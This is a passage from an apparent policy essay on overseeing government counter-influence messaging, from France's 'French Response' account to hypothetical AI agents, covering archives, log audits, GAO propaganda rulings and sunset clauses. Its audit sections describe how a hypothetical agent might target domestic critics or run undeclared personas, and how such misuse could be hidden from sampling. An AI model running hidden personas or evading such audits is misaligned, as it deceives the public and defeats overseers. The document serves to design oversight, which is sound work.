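The French foreign ministry's French Response is a well-known example of an openly attributed account. The ministry launched it on X in September 2025 and has since extended it to TikTok. The account answers claims about France with memes and sarcasm, often in English. To Vima's *The sickest burns on the internet right now* reports that career diplomats, former journalists and community managers run it, and that an adviser in the minister's office helps supervise them.

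It is not yet a counter-influence agent. Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, the ministry's director of communications, told deputies in May 2026 that the ministry used AI mainly to monitor posts and detect attacks (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026). It is less clear how much of the rest is automatic. In a written question, *French Response* (2025), Guiniot, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, noted that the ministry had told the press to expect some automation, and asked how much there was and what it cost.

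The account's most viewed post, from January 2026, was a photograph of Elon Musk at a rally, posted in reply to his question about why the British government was "so fascist". It drew 8.3 million views and helped increase the account's following from about 12,000 to more than 185,000. By May the account had over 200,000 followers.

Total reach is harder to establish. *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a ministry figure of about 15 million impressions a week, which would come to about 65 million a month. To Vima reports the ministry's figure as roughly 35 million views a month. The two figures may cover different weeks or count different things, and neither measures whether readers changed their minds. Lebrun-Damiens offered one sign of effect, that the content the account challenges sometimes disappears after a reply.

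None of the replies that Nilsson-Julien and To Vima describe went to a French politician. Most went to Americans or Russians, including Marco Rubio, Musk and a Fox News presenter. In one reply, the account mocked "Loetitia", a pro-Russian user who had shared a video with doctored emails linking President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. Nilsson-Julien does not give her nationality. She may be a persona invented by a Russian operator, or she may be a French citizen who believed the video, in which case the ministry mocked a domestic critic in front of some 180,000 followers. A correction was justified either way, but ridicule is harder to justify if she is a French citizen. Because the reply is public and signed, anyone can ask whether the ministry mocked one of its own citizens.

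The account's remit leaves room for such cases. Viginum has to find artificial or automated spreading before it can call something interference, but Lebrun-Damiens said his ministry also responds to authentic accounts that use no artificial amplification. He said, roughly, that French Response exists to correct perceptions that somebody has deliberately distorted to France's disadvantage. That standard depends on content and motive, so it might well cover a French deputy who accused the government of plotting a coup in Africa. The safeguard he cited is that the account is aimed at foreign opinion and its audience is very largely foreign.

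The most serious complaint concerns messages that carry no label from the ministry. Bastien Lachaud, a deputy from Saintoul's left-wing opposition party, La France insoumise (LFI), raised it in June 2026 in *Recours à des influenceurs dans le cadre de la cellule « French Response »*. He cited press reports that the team behind the account works closely with influencers, sends them monitoring material and suggests reactions. Both deputies wrote that some of these influencers attack LFI on X and asked the minister how the team chooses them. The public broadcaster franceinfo examined Lachaud's accusation in *Vrai ou faux. Le gouvernement recrute-t-il des "influenceurs" qui "calomnient les insoumis"* (2026).

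These allegations come from the party that says it is the victim. Neither written question cites an instruction from the ministry to attack LFI, and people who dislike the party could have criticised it unprompted. But nobody can tell whether the ministry prompted them by reading French Response's posts, because the influencers post under their own names. To close this gap, the labelling duty would have to cover anyone who posts a reaction the ministry suggested, and require them to say where it came from. The same duty should cover the several dozen volunteers the ministry is selecting for a new "informational reserve", which is to help shape and spread French narratives.

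### What a public archive would add

A label restrains only the programme that uses it. A ministry could sign everything on its official account while a contractor ran undisclosed personas. Labelled agents can also still attack critics openly, for example by sending a campaigner fifty signed rebuttals in a day. On this view, labels mostly burden the governments least likely to misuse their agents.

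The objection is right about hidden programmes but weaker on open attacks, because a government that has to keep every labelled message in a public archive gives its critics evidence of those attacks. Each entry would need to contain the text, the time, the account that posted it, the post it answered and the foreign operation that justified the reply. It should also contain a cryptographic hash of the previous entry, so that outsiders who have kept a copy of the archive can detect deletions.

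An archive lets people test for a pattern in the agent's replies, which can reveal more about a government's intentions than one rude reply. Suppose the agent in the radar station example has sent 200 replies to real residents who repeated the false cancer claim, and the archive shows that 180 went to members of the protest campaign. Researchers take a sample of all the residents who repeated the claim and find that only 30% belong to the campaign. If the agent had chosen among them at random, about 60 replies would have gone to campaign members, and a random choice would almost never produce 180. The ministry might have an innocent explanation, such as campaign members having more followers, but it would have to give it. The test depends on the researchers' sample because the archive holds only the posts that the agent answered.

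An archive of replies is also a list of people who disagreed with the government. The independent body that keeps it could replace private individuals' names with codes, let each person look up their own account, and publish the totals. Members of parliament and other public figures could appear by name.

The archive should not depend on a social media company. French Response posts on X, which is owned by Musk, a frequent target of its replies. X could suspend the account or restrict searches of it at any time, but a national library could preserve the posts. According to the Supramundane Agency's *La souveraineté numérique se construit par étapes* (2026), Robin Berjon and Nicolas Hénin made a broader criticism in Le Monde, calling the account a tactical answer to a strategic problem. They argue that the state is responding to hostile content while lending legitimacy to the channel that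 spreads it, and that it should invest in well-governed platforms instead.

An archive can make the law on hidden personas simpler, although it won't find them. If a statute requires every government message to appear in the archive, any message left out is unlawful, regardless of who received it or what the ministry intended. A critic who had traced a persona to a ministry would then only have to show that one of the persona's messages was missing from the archive.

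These measures assume that evidence of attacks on critics would embarrass a government, but it may not. French Response grew fastest after it ridiculed one of the most famous men in the world. If ridiculing the leader of the opposition proved just as popular, a minister could do so while signing every post and archiving it promptly. The only obstacle would be a limit on whom the account may answer.

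## Auditing what the agents did

A public archive contains only the messages that a ministry was willing to sign. To learn what else its agent did, somebody outside the ministry has to examine the agent log, which records the agent's instructions, targets, drafts, posts and human approvals. An auditor reading that log could find a citizen on the target list, an undeclared persona or a profile of a journalist, even if nobody affected had noticed anything to complain about.

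### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the ministry that wants the radar station runs an agent against the foreign network for a year, and the agent posts a million messages. The auditors would need a log with at least these entries.

| Log entry | What auditors compare it with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with the author and time of every change | The mandate | A switch from answering accounts to answering claims |
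| Targets, with the evidence for each | The foreign-link test | A citizen listed as a foreign operator |
| Posts and profiles collected | The limits on collection | A file on a critic |
| Drafts, including blocked ones | The published messages | Attempts to answer people off the list |
| Published messages | The platform's own count | Messages missing from the log |
| Human approvals, with the time taken | The number of cases | An official who approved 400 cases in ten minutes |

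Blocked drafts are easy to overlook. If the gate stopped 3,000 replies to villagers in one week, somebody had probably told the agent to argue with the villagers, even though they never saw the replies.

The ministry needs a working copy of the log to run the agent. The auditors should receive their own copy as the software writes it, so that nobody can alter the year's entries before the audit begins. The auditors should also answer to the legislature, because a ministry's internal auditors, even if they are honest, work for the minister whose agent they are examining.

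After the year ends, the auditors pick messages at random and open the full file behind each one. They check who received the message, what evidence put that account on the list, which instruction produced the text and who approved it. The ministry must not choose the messages or know in advance which ones the auditors will pick.

The law should define a breach before the agent starts work. Breaches would include a reply to an account that was not on the approved list, a listing whose evidence did not meet the foreign-link test, a message that hid its source, and an unauthorised change of instructions. Intent should affect only the penalty, since a single mistaken listing calls for a correction, while an order to pursue the villagers may warrant prosecution.

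The ministry should get a few weeks to correct factual errors in the draft report. The final version should go to a legislative committee that includes opposition members, with a public version that omits private individuals' names. The auditors should tell the people whom the agent wrongly targeted. The law must also specify what happens when the auditors find a fault. The most useful rule would probably be that the agent automatically stops replying to the affected kind of account until the auditors confirm that the ministry has fixed the fault. Otherwise the agent can keep replying to those accounts while the ministry disputes the finding.

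### How many messages the auditors must read

If a share *p* of the messages are misused and the auditors read *n* messages at random, then

chance of reading at least one misused message = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fraction *p* of an agent's messages attack domestic critics, auditors need to read about 3/*p* randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. Suppose 100 of the agent's million messages were attacks, or 1 in 10,000. The auditors would need to read about 30,000 messages. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

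Auditors can read far fewer messages if they sample from a higher-risk group. Misuse is more likely in messages that go to recently listed accounts, are sent in the days after someone changes the agents' instructions, or name a domestic politician. If auditors can isolate 20,000 messages that include all 100 misused ones, the rate in that group is 1 in 200, and a random sample of about 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

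The auditor must also recognise a breach when reading one, which can be hard. A reply to the father who believes the cancer claim may be word for word the same as a reply to the invented mother. Only the evidence about the recipient distinguishes them, and that evidence may be thin or wrong. If reviewers recognise only a share *s* of the breaches they read, the number of messages they must read rises to about 3/(*ps*).

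| Where the auditors look | Misuse rate | Messages to read if reviewers recognise every breach | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (2,500 hours) | 60,000 (5,000 hours) |
| An isolated group | 1 in 200 | 600 (50 hours) | 1,200 (100 hours) |
| Messages flagged by an AI reviewer | 1 in 112 | 335 (28 hours) | 670 (56 hours) |

The last row assumes that an AI model reads all million messages, flags 90 of the 100 misused ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 flags would be right. A flag alone would not justify accusing anyone, but the flagged messages would give human auditors a much better group to sample from than the full million. American auditors may be able to build such a tool, since the AI strategy that GAO (2026) published in August describes an Innovation Lab that pilots new tools and tests new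 uses of AI. If the reviewing model and the agent come from the same developer, however, both could make the same mistakes about which accounts are foreign.

If the isolated group contains only half the misused messages, the auditors must read twice as many, and if it contains none, they will find no misuse there however many they read. An official who learned the auditors' criteria could keep misuse out of the group. Auditors should therefore change the criteria from year to year and always read some messages from the rest of the log.

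A clean result also doesn't rule out misuse. If the auditors read 30,000 random messages out of a million and find no breach, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but that still allows nearly 100 misused messages. For example, forty personas could each have sent one message to the same campaigner. The auditors would need to read about 75,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 40. If the campaigner complained, they could search the log for the campaigner's account. An audit office that accepts complaints from the public will therefore catch some abuses that a random sample of practical size would miss.

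### Why agents could be easier to audit than staff

Senators investigating COINTELPRO had to reconstruct decisions from memos and testimony years later, and the Global Engagement Center's telephone inquiry left auditors no records. But auditors can see exactly what an AI agent received before it wrote a message.

Auditors can also rerun an agent on a saved case with one detail changed and compare the drafts, which they can't do with a civil servant. If the agent ignores a villager who complains about the cost of the radar station but replies when the same complaint mentions the minister, the auditors have found that mentioning the minister triggers a reply. They need the model version, instructions and settings the agent originally used, so the contract must forbid the supplier from deleting them.

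Auditors still have to interview staff, because the log does not record why people acted as they did. It can show that a technician changed an instruction on 4 May, but not that a minister's adviser phoned the day before.

Secrecy removes much of this advantage. If the ministry classifies the log, only auditors with security clearance can read it. They may have to classify their report too, and they cannot tell the campaigner what they found. Some secrecy is justified because the log shows which foreign networks the government has identified and how. But the auditors can publish how many citizens the agent answered by mistake without revealing the evidence about those networks.

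A log that the ministry can edit is worse than none, since it may clear a guilty official. Chained hashes, as in the public archive, let auditors detect altered or deleted entries if they received the hashes when the entries were logged. They do not reveal messages that were never logged, such as those of a second agent. Auditors need outside records to find those, including the platform's count of posts and the bills for computing and accounts. If an agency paid for three million messages and logged one million, it needs to explain the difference.

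An agency that keeps the records can interfere with an audit, as the Senate intelligence committee found when it investigated the CIA's detention programme. Committee staff had to read CIA files on computers the CIA provided, in a building the CIA controlled. In March 2014 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, told the Senate that CIA personnel had cut off the staff's access to about 900 documents in 2010. The CIA's inspector general later found that agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's side of the network. The committee still finished its report, but few auditors have its powers and staff.

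### GAO's covert propaganda decisions

GAO has the longest American record of judging hidden government messages. It has usually done so when someone in Congress asked.

In 2004 GAO examined news videos that the agency running Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, had sent to television stations. The stations could broadcast the videos unaltered, and they knew who had made them but viewers did not. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004) held that distributing the videos broke the yearly propaganda ban and the Antideficiency Act, and that the agency had to report the violation to Congress and the president. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2005) also found a violation in similar videos from the White House drug policy office. According to GAO, a House subcommittee had obtained the drug office's tape in September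 2002, more than two years before the decision.

Within six weeks of the drug policy decision, GAO's *Reconsideration of B-303495* (2005) answered a request to withdraw it. In March the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent every general counsel in the executive branch a memorandum, *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* (2005). It advised them that the ban did not apply to videos that informed people about a programme without advocating a viewpoint, and that GAO's contrary opinion did not bind them. GAO stood by both decisions in testimony to the Senate that May. The administration's lawyers had thus given agencies a second official reading of the same law, which was more convenient for them than GAO's.

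In February 2005, some senators proposed a bill to strengthen the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*, it would have fined officials who authorised illegal propaganda, protected staff who reported it, and let private citizens sue. It did not become law. All three provisions would help a critic who finds a hidden agent today.

The 2015 case against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the closest to what an AI agent might do. To win support for a proposed rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, the EPA used Thunderclap, a service that posts one message simultaneously from the accounts of everyone who has signed up. At 2 p.m. on 29 September 2014, the EPA's message appeared on 980 accounts, with a potential audience of about 1.8 million people. It was written in the first person, calling clean water "important to me" and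 declaring support for the EPA's efforts.

People who signed up could see that the EPA had created the campaign, but their friends and followers could not. GAO treated that as decisive in *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). Disclosing the source to the people who pass on a message is not enough if its intended readers cannot identify that source. GAO cleared another part of the campaign, in which the EPA offered ready-made tweets that ended with its own account name.

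The EPA (2016) rejected the finding the following September, almost two years after the message went out. Its administrator argued that the 980 supporters had freely chosen to post and could have rewritten the text. She also cited a 2009 decision in which GAO cleared the Pentagon over talking points it gave to retired officers who appeared on television as analysts, having found no evidence that the Pentagon concealed its role or paid for favourable comment. She concluded that because no violation had occurred, "no disciplinary action has been taken", and no further steps were necessary.

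The EPA had a point about consistency, since viewers of the retired officers did not necessarily know where the talking points came from either. But the officers spoke in their own words, while Thunderclap posted the EPA's words unless a supporter changed them. So when an embassy recruits influencers, giving them a finished post that doesn't name the government as its source looks unlawful under the EPA decision if the readers are American. Offering them unpaid suggestions might be lawful under the 2009 decision.

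Senator James Inhofe requested the investigation in June 2015, the EPA supplied documents in August, and GAO ruled in December. It was fairly quick because the campaign page was public and the EPA cooperated. If an agency used a covert persona, nobody in Congress would know what to ask about, and an agency that refused to cooperate could delay an investigation for years.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2023) cleared the Medicare agency over contracts for communication services, partly because the contractors' orders did not call for prohibited propaganda. A counter-influence agent's orders might not call for it either, so GAO would have to read what the agent posted. It would also have to establish who the readers were, because the yearly ban covers propaganda purposes "within the United States". Only the log is likely to show how many Americans the agent answered.

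### What Congress learns

Hoover told a few outsiders about COINTELPRO, and apparently none of them asked for more information. Congress therefore gave the duty to ask to two intelligence committees, which the Senate created in 1976 and the House in 1977. The law requires the intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can read secret material, question officials in closed session, issue subpoenas and recommend cuts to an agency's budget.

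These powers would cover an AI agent that ran personas for the CIA, at least if the committees knew to ask for its log. They less clearly cover one run by the Pentagon or an embassy, because the armed services committees normally oversee military psychological operations and the foreign affairs committees oversee the State Department. If several agencies shared the work, each committee might see a lawful part of an operation that was unlawful as a whole. A single committee should have the right to read the entire log, whichever agencies contributed to it.

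Members of Congress who discover a problem must still protect classified information, so a member might know for months that an agent was answering Americans and be unable to tell them. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

A December 2022 law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after a combatant commander's new psychological operations plan takes effect or an existing plan changes in scope. This is stricter than the covert action rule, which uses six factors to decide what is significant. But the Pentagon judges what counts as a change in scope, so it might not report a switch from answering accounts to answering claims.

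A notice also describes what a commander planned rather than what the agent did, which is what critics need to know. In September 2022, the Pentagon began a review of its persona operations that looked at past messages. But its own staff did the review, so it was not an audit, and the public learned of the findings mainly from a Reuters investigation almost two years later.

Reports to Congress have multiplied, but Congress has not necessarily learned more from them. The Pentagon owed Congress about 500 reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Fortune (2026) cites. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI could now draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200. That is sensible for a report nobody reads, but a report on a counter-influence agent would then be one AI system's summary of another's log, and perhaps no official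 would have looked at the messages. The committee should therefore receive the log as well as the summary.

### Capacity and independence in late 2026

An auditor must first know that an agent exists. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt. It therefore does not have to list any software that runs covert personas, though it is the department most likely to run them.

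The Pentagon's own supervision of AI is thinly staffed. In October 2026 GAO reported that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The department had also not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan by April, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The division is part of the Pentagon and would not audit agents itself, but an office like it would have to insist on proper logs before a commander switched an agent on, and three people have little power to do that in a department that size.

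Inspectors general are closer to real auditors. They work inside departments but report to both the department's head and Congress, and one of them produced the audits of the Global Engagement Center. On 24 January 2025 President Trump fired more than a dozen. The Defense and State inspectors general were among the eight who sued, according to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The two-sentence dismissal email cited "changing priorities". The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal.

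In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that the president had broken that law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general (Government Executive, 2025). She found no irreparable harm because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. She then paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. In June 2026 the Court widened that power, overturning a 90-year-old precedent (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). In July Reyes told both sides to prepare for a decision without a trial. The inspectors general may still be awarded back pay, but they are very unlikely to get their jobs back.

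The offices still exist and their career auditors still work. By September 2025 the president had nominated new inspectors general for five of the agencies, CBS News reported. A new appointee may be tough, but each now knows that a president can dismiss an inspector general in two sentences and that a court may call the dismissal unlawful without reversing it. An inspector general would therefore need some courage to report that the White House had used an agent on its critics.

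GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress, and only Congress can remove the comptroller general during a 15-year term, which makes the choice of comptroller general unusually important. The post has been vacant since 30 December 2025. In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. According to *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026), GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of unlawfully withholding money, and the administration replies that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive branch.

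The Project On Government Oversight, which campaigns for stronger oversight, objects in *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) that Ueland would be judging decisions his own office had made. It also complains that a bipartisan commission of Congress had less than 24 hours to suggest candidates, when the previous search took over a year. Ueland spent years as a senior Senate aide and might defend Congress's powers once in office. But at the hearing he said he had not read GAO's rulings against the administration because he did not want to prejudge them, though he could have read them without doing so. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*, reports that the nomination has cleared committee. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, is keeping it out of a planned vote on a group of nominees, so the Senate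 would have to consider Ueland separately.

All these auditors depend on agencies keeping records. The National Archives has told agencies to keep AI inputs and outputs that they rely on for decisions or official business, and a counter-influence agent's log clearly qualifies. But agencies themselves decide what counts as personal convenience and what counts as an official record, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. An agency might keep an agent's published posts but discard its drafts and instructions as working material, which would leave auditors with roughly what the public could already see.

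In late October 2026 two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed briefing on how it keeps such records. They were concerned about reports that Trump had consulted Grok about presidential decisions, but their questions about the retention of inputs and outputs, supplier contracts and controls on access to data would apply equally to influence agents. As members of the minority, they could only ask. When Democrats take control of the House in January, its committees will be able to subpoena any records that have been kept.

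## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends the agent's legal basis on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which makes it harder for a ministry to ignore a damning audit. The agent's supporters must win a vote to keep it running, whereas under an ordinary law its opponents must win a vote to stop it. Any member whose support they need can first ask for the agent log or a narrower mandate.

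How much this protects critics depends on what expires.

| What expires | What stops | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal power | New uses of the power | Uses approved before the deadline | American surveillance under section 702, which outlasted its law in June 2026 |
| A body | The office | The same work in another office | The Global Engagement Center, whose staff and money moved elsewhere |
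| Funding | Spending from one account | Work paid for from another | Pentagon money that Congress let the center receive |
| Technical access | Posting through accounts that an outside body controls | A copy of the agent with other accounts | A signed target list whose entries lapse after 30 days |

Ending the funding, like cancelling a contract, does less to stop an agent than to stop an office full of people.

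### The Global Engagement Center

The closest test so far is the end of the State Department's Global Engagement Center. President Obama created it by executive order in March 2016 to respond to terrorist groups. That December, Congress wrote the center into law and greatly broadened its purpose, to "counter foreign state and non-state propaganda and disinformation efforts" that threatened the security of the United States or its allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Engagement Center* records that the statute set the center to end after eight years. The statute also let the Pentagon transfer up to $60 million to the center in each of its first two years.

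The center's purpose was entirely foreign, and critics mainly objected to the organisations it funded. It had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, which supplied advertising companies with a blacklist of conservative news outlets, according to The Denver Gazette's *State Department notifies Congress of plans to shutter ‘censorship’ agency*. That article came from the Washington Examiner, whose own reporting had started the dispute. KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reports that Texas and two conservative media companies sued the State Department in December 2023 for funding technology that could "render disfavored press outlets unprofitable". A Republican-led House committee followed with a 66-page report in September 2024, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Embattled State Department office skirted mandate in funding ‘censorship’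 groups*.

It is much less clear that the center's grants paid for work against Americans. The Office of Rep. Brian Mast's *While Taxpayers Were Sleeping*, another Republican report, accuses the center of having "indirectly supported domestic censorship" by funding groups that suppress American speech in their general work. But it concedes that the grantees did not themselves use the funded technology and research for this. Defenders reject the whole charge, which a letter to Rubio from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025) calls a "baseless conspiracy theory". "Baseless" is too strong, since the grant was real, and "censorship" is also a strong word for a list that advertisers could ignore. Both sides could point to something true because a foreign-only mandate restricts what a government buys from a grantee but not the grantee's other work.

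Legislators deciding on a renewal look at the abuses that trouble them that year. In 2024, the center's opponents did not press the best-documented case of its money being used against American critics, the Iran Disinformation Project, whose targets had mostly criticised a Republican president.

At first the deadline worked as its designers would have hoped, because supporters proposed new safeguards to win votes for an extension to 2031. The secretary of state would have had to keep the center's grants from groups that would engage in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship, and to certify this to Congress before paying. The final defence bill left the proposals out. A spending bill of 17 December 2024 would have added one year, but the House did not advance it, and the spending law that Congress passed four days later did not mention the center. The center's authority expired on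 23 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024).

Congress could consider a 2022 finding by the department's inspector general that the center was "generally effective" at supporting other agencies, though it did not lead them as the law required. Congress had also demanded a report on the inspector's recommendations by June 2024. But the center closed because two large bills omitted it. There was no official finding on whether the censorship charge was true, and the proposed safeguards disappeared along with the center.

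### Where the center's work went

The department had told Congress that it would move the center's staff and funding to other bureaus. Much of the work continued in a new office called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. The funding survived, although Oxford Analytica describes the lapse as a failure to renew it. Congress had not created the new office, so no statute defined its purpose or gave it an end date. The sunset clause therefore left a similar programme running for almost four months with fewer legal limits.

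Rubio closed the new office in April 2025 and put all 40 staff on leave. The department had dismissed about 80 contractors the month before, according to The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*. Rubio said the office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", but his statement gave no details, KSL notes. A secretary of state who supported the office could have kept it open.

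The State Department has repeatedly replaced such offices. Between 2006 and 2011, it set up three earlier centres in succession to coordinate messages against terrorist groups. Eleven months after the closure, embassies were assigned to answer foreign propaganda in the March 2026 cable. Congress set no end date for that campaign either. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon, the embassies' partner in this work, has very different goals from the State Department.

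Other work became less visible to the public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence transferred the functions of its Foreign Malign Influence Center to two other intelligence bodies in 2025 and disclosed little else about the change, Nextgov/FCW reported. Private firms are also taking on more of the work. Black Iceberg Holdings, which had operated out of public view for more than a year, asked adult performers to include scenes such as opening a refrigerator on camera, so that North Korean soldiers would see how people live elsewhere. Nextgov/FCW names no government client, but if a government did buy such a service, a sunset clause would have no office to close.

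The lapse therefore did not end the government's counter-influence work. The government lost much of its capacity to study foreign campaigns, which poses less danger to critics than messaging does, while the messaging resumed in parts of government that do not need Congress to renew their authority.

### The 2026 dispute over the center's files

The argument over what the center had done continued after it closed. On 21 August 2026, Sarah Rogers of the State Department published documents on X that she said showed the center taking part in a "censorship-by-proxy operation" during the 2020 election. According to DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, Rogers had first tried to leak them to an online activist known as DataRepublican, who revealed the attempt because she thought Rogers was asking her to break the law.

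The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that DiResta helped to run, so she is defending her own work. However, her account is fairly easy to check because a House Republican had released the files three years earlier. DiResta (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the files contain 15 relevant tips from the center, 13 of which mention foreign state media. The researchers passed nine on to platforms, which made their own decisions, and none of the 15 included a request to censor anything.

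Fifteen tips are very weak evidence of a large censorship scheme, and tips about foreign state media fit the center's mandate. The tips don't resolve the separate complaint about its grants. A court could still rule on parts of that complaint, but the sunset clause did not require anyone to investigate it before the center closed.

### Section 215 and section 702

Surveillance law has a longer record with sunset clauses. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI demand business records in terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress set it to expire in 2005 and then extended it several times. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a secret court's reading of the law. Congress extended the power in 2010 and 2011, while the public did not know about the bulk collection. Edward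 Snowden revealed it in 2013, and Congress ended it at the next deadline, in June 2015. The deadlines had been just as firm in 2011, but voters knew more by 2015. An agent that works through covert personas could easily be renewed several times before voters learned how it was being used.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the matter. The lapse was only partial, because the FBI could still use the expired power in investigations that had begun before the deadline and for offences committed before it. For anything new, it returned to a narrower business-records rule that predated the Act.

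Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act resembles a counter-influence mandate more closely. Its lawful targets are foreigners abroad, but the agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with them, and the FBI can search the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a House amendment to require warrants for these searches failed on a 212–212 tie. The final law tightened the FBI's rules on searches, widened the range of companies that must cooperate and cut the next term to two years.

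That term ended in April 2026. The House rejected a five-year renewal and the 18-month one that Trump had demanded, then extended the law to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). Hours before that deadline, Congress added 45 days, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such extensions "a regular ritual".

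By early June legislators seemed close to renewing Section 702 for three years with moderate reforms. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally back the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was the president's pick, and it lapsed for the first time on 12 June. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) puts more of the blame on Republican leaders, who had not allowed floor votes on substantial reforms. EPIC campaigns for those reforms, but it is right about procedure, because a deadline gives leverage mainly to whoever decides what the legislature may vote on.

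The surveillance continued after the law lapsed, because a special court authorises it for a year at a time and the law lets each authorisation run its course. Companies that refuse to hand over messages risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the current authorisation lasts until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. If a law on counter-influence agents worked this way, a ministry could approve a year-long campaign the day before it expired and run all of it.

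Congress had still not renewed section 702 in late November. The lapse resulted from objections to Pulte rather than a review of the programme's results, but refusing renewal on those grounds was arguably a good use of a sunset clause. An expiring power lets legislators consider who will hold it next before they renew it, whereas a permanent power passes automatically to each new official.

### What research on sunset clauses finds

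In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen makes the theoretical case that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because legislators know more when they vote the second time. Rebecca Kysar is more sceptical. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a paper on tax law, she argues that repeated deadlines give lobbyists and legislators more chances to trade favours. A contractor whose income depends on a counter-influence agent would lobby for every renewal.

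American states have the most experience with sunset clauses, having begun to put end dates on their agencies in 1976. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the results, found that 36 states had adopted such laws and about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies, though they often changed how agencies worked. Texas kept its system, which is run by a commission. Each agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff publish a report, the public testifies, and then the legislature votes. Since 1977 Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 others elsewhere. Many of the agencies that states reviewed were small licensing boards, so we can't predict from these figures what would happen to a secret national security programme. But sunset reviews probably lead to amendment or transfer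 more often than to outright abolition.

Emergency powers have often outlived their deadlines. Britain passed a temporary counter-terrorism act in 1974, after the Birmingham pub bombings, and kept renewing or re-enacting its powers until a permanent law replaced them in 2000. Canada's parliament let two counter-terrorism powers lapse in 2007, including preventive arrest, but restored both in 2013.

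### When a lapse removes a useful defence

Legislators can also end an effective programme for reasons that have little to do with its performance. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that closing the State Department's office and dismantling broadcasters such as Voice of America meant "completely ceding the global information space to our adversaries", KSL reported. Greene (2025) warned in *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research* that the closure, with other cuts, could leave the country unaware of foreign campaigns. Oxford Analytica adds that Washington cut back just as AI was making Chinese operations larger and more credible.

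It is hard to judge how much was lost. Oxford Analytica itself finds that Chinese campaigns have had limited impact so far. DiResta reports that six Chinese and Iranian networks targeting the 2022 midterm elections produced 705,864 tweets, 592,333 of which received no likes. Losing an office that tracked such networks probably did little damage at first, but the damage could grow if AI agents find real audiences.

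Politicians can also use a sunset deadline as leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held up a routine bill that the state medical board needed to survive, to force a special session on other issues. Foreign influence operators would welcome a similar fight over renewing the agents that defend a country against them.

The best answer is to have only the agent's power to reply expire. Detection and public warnings are more useful and less dangerous, so they could rest on permanent law with strict limits on data collection. If a partisan deadlock then blocked renewal, the agent would have to stop replying, but the government could still detect influence campaigns and warn the public about them.

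### Terms for an agent's sunset clause

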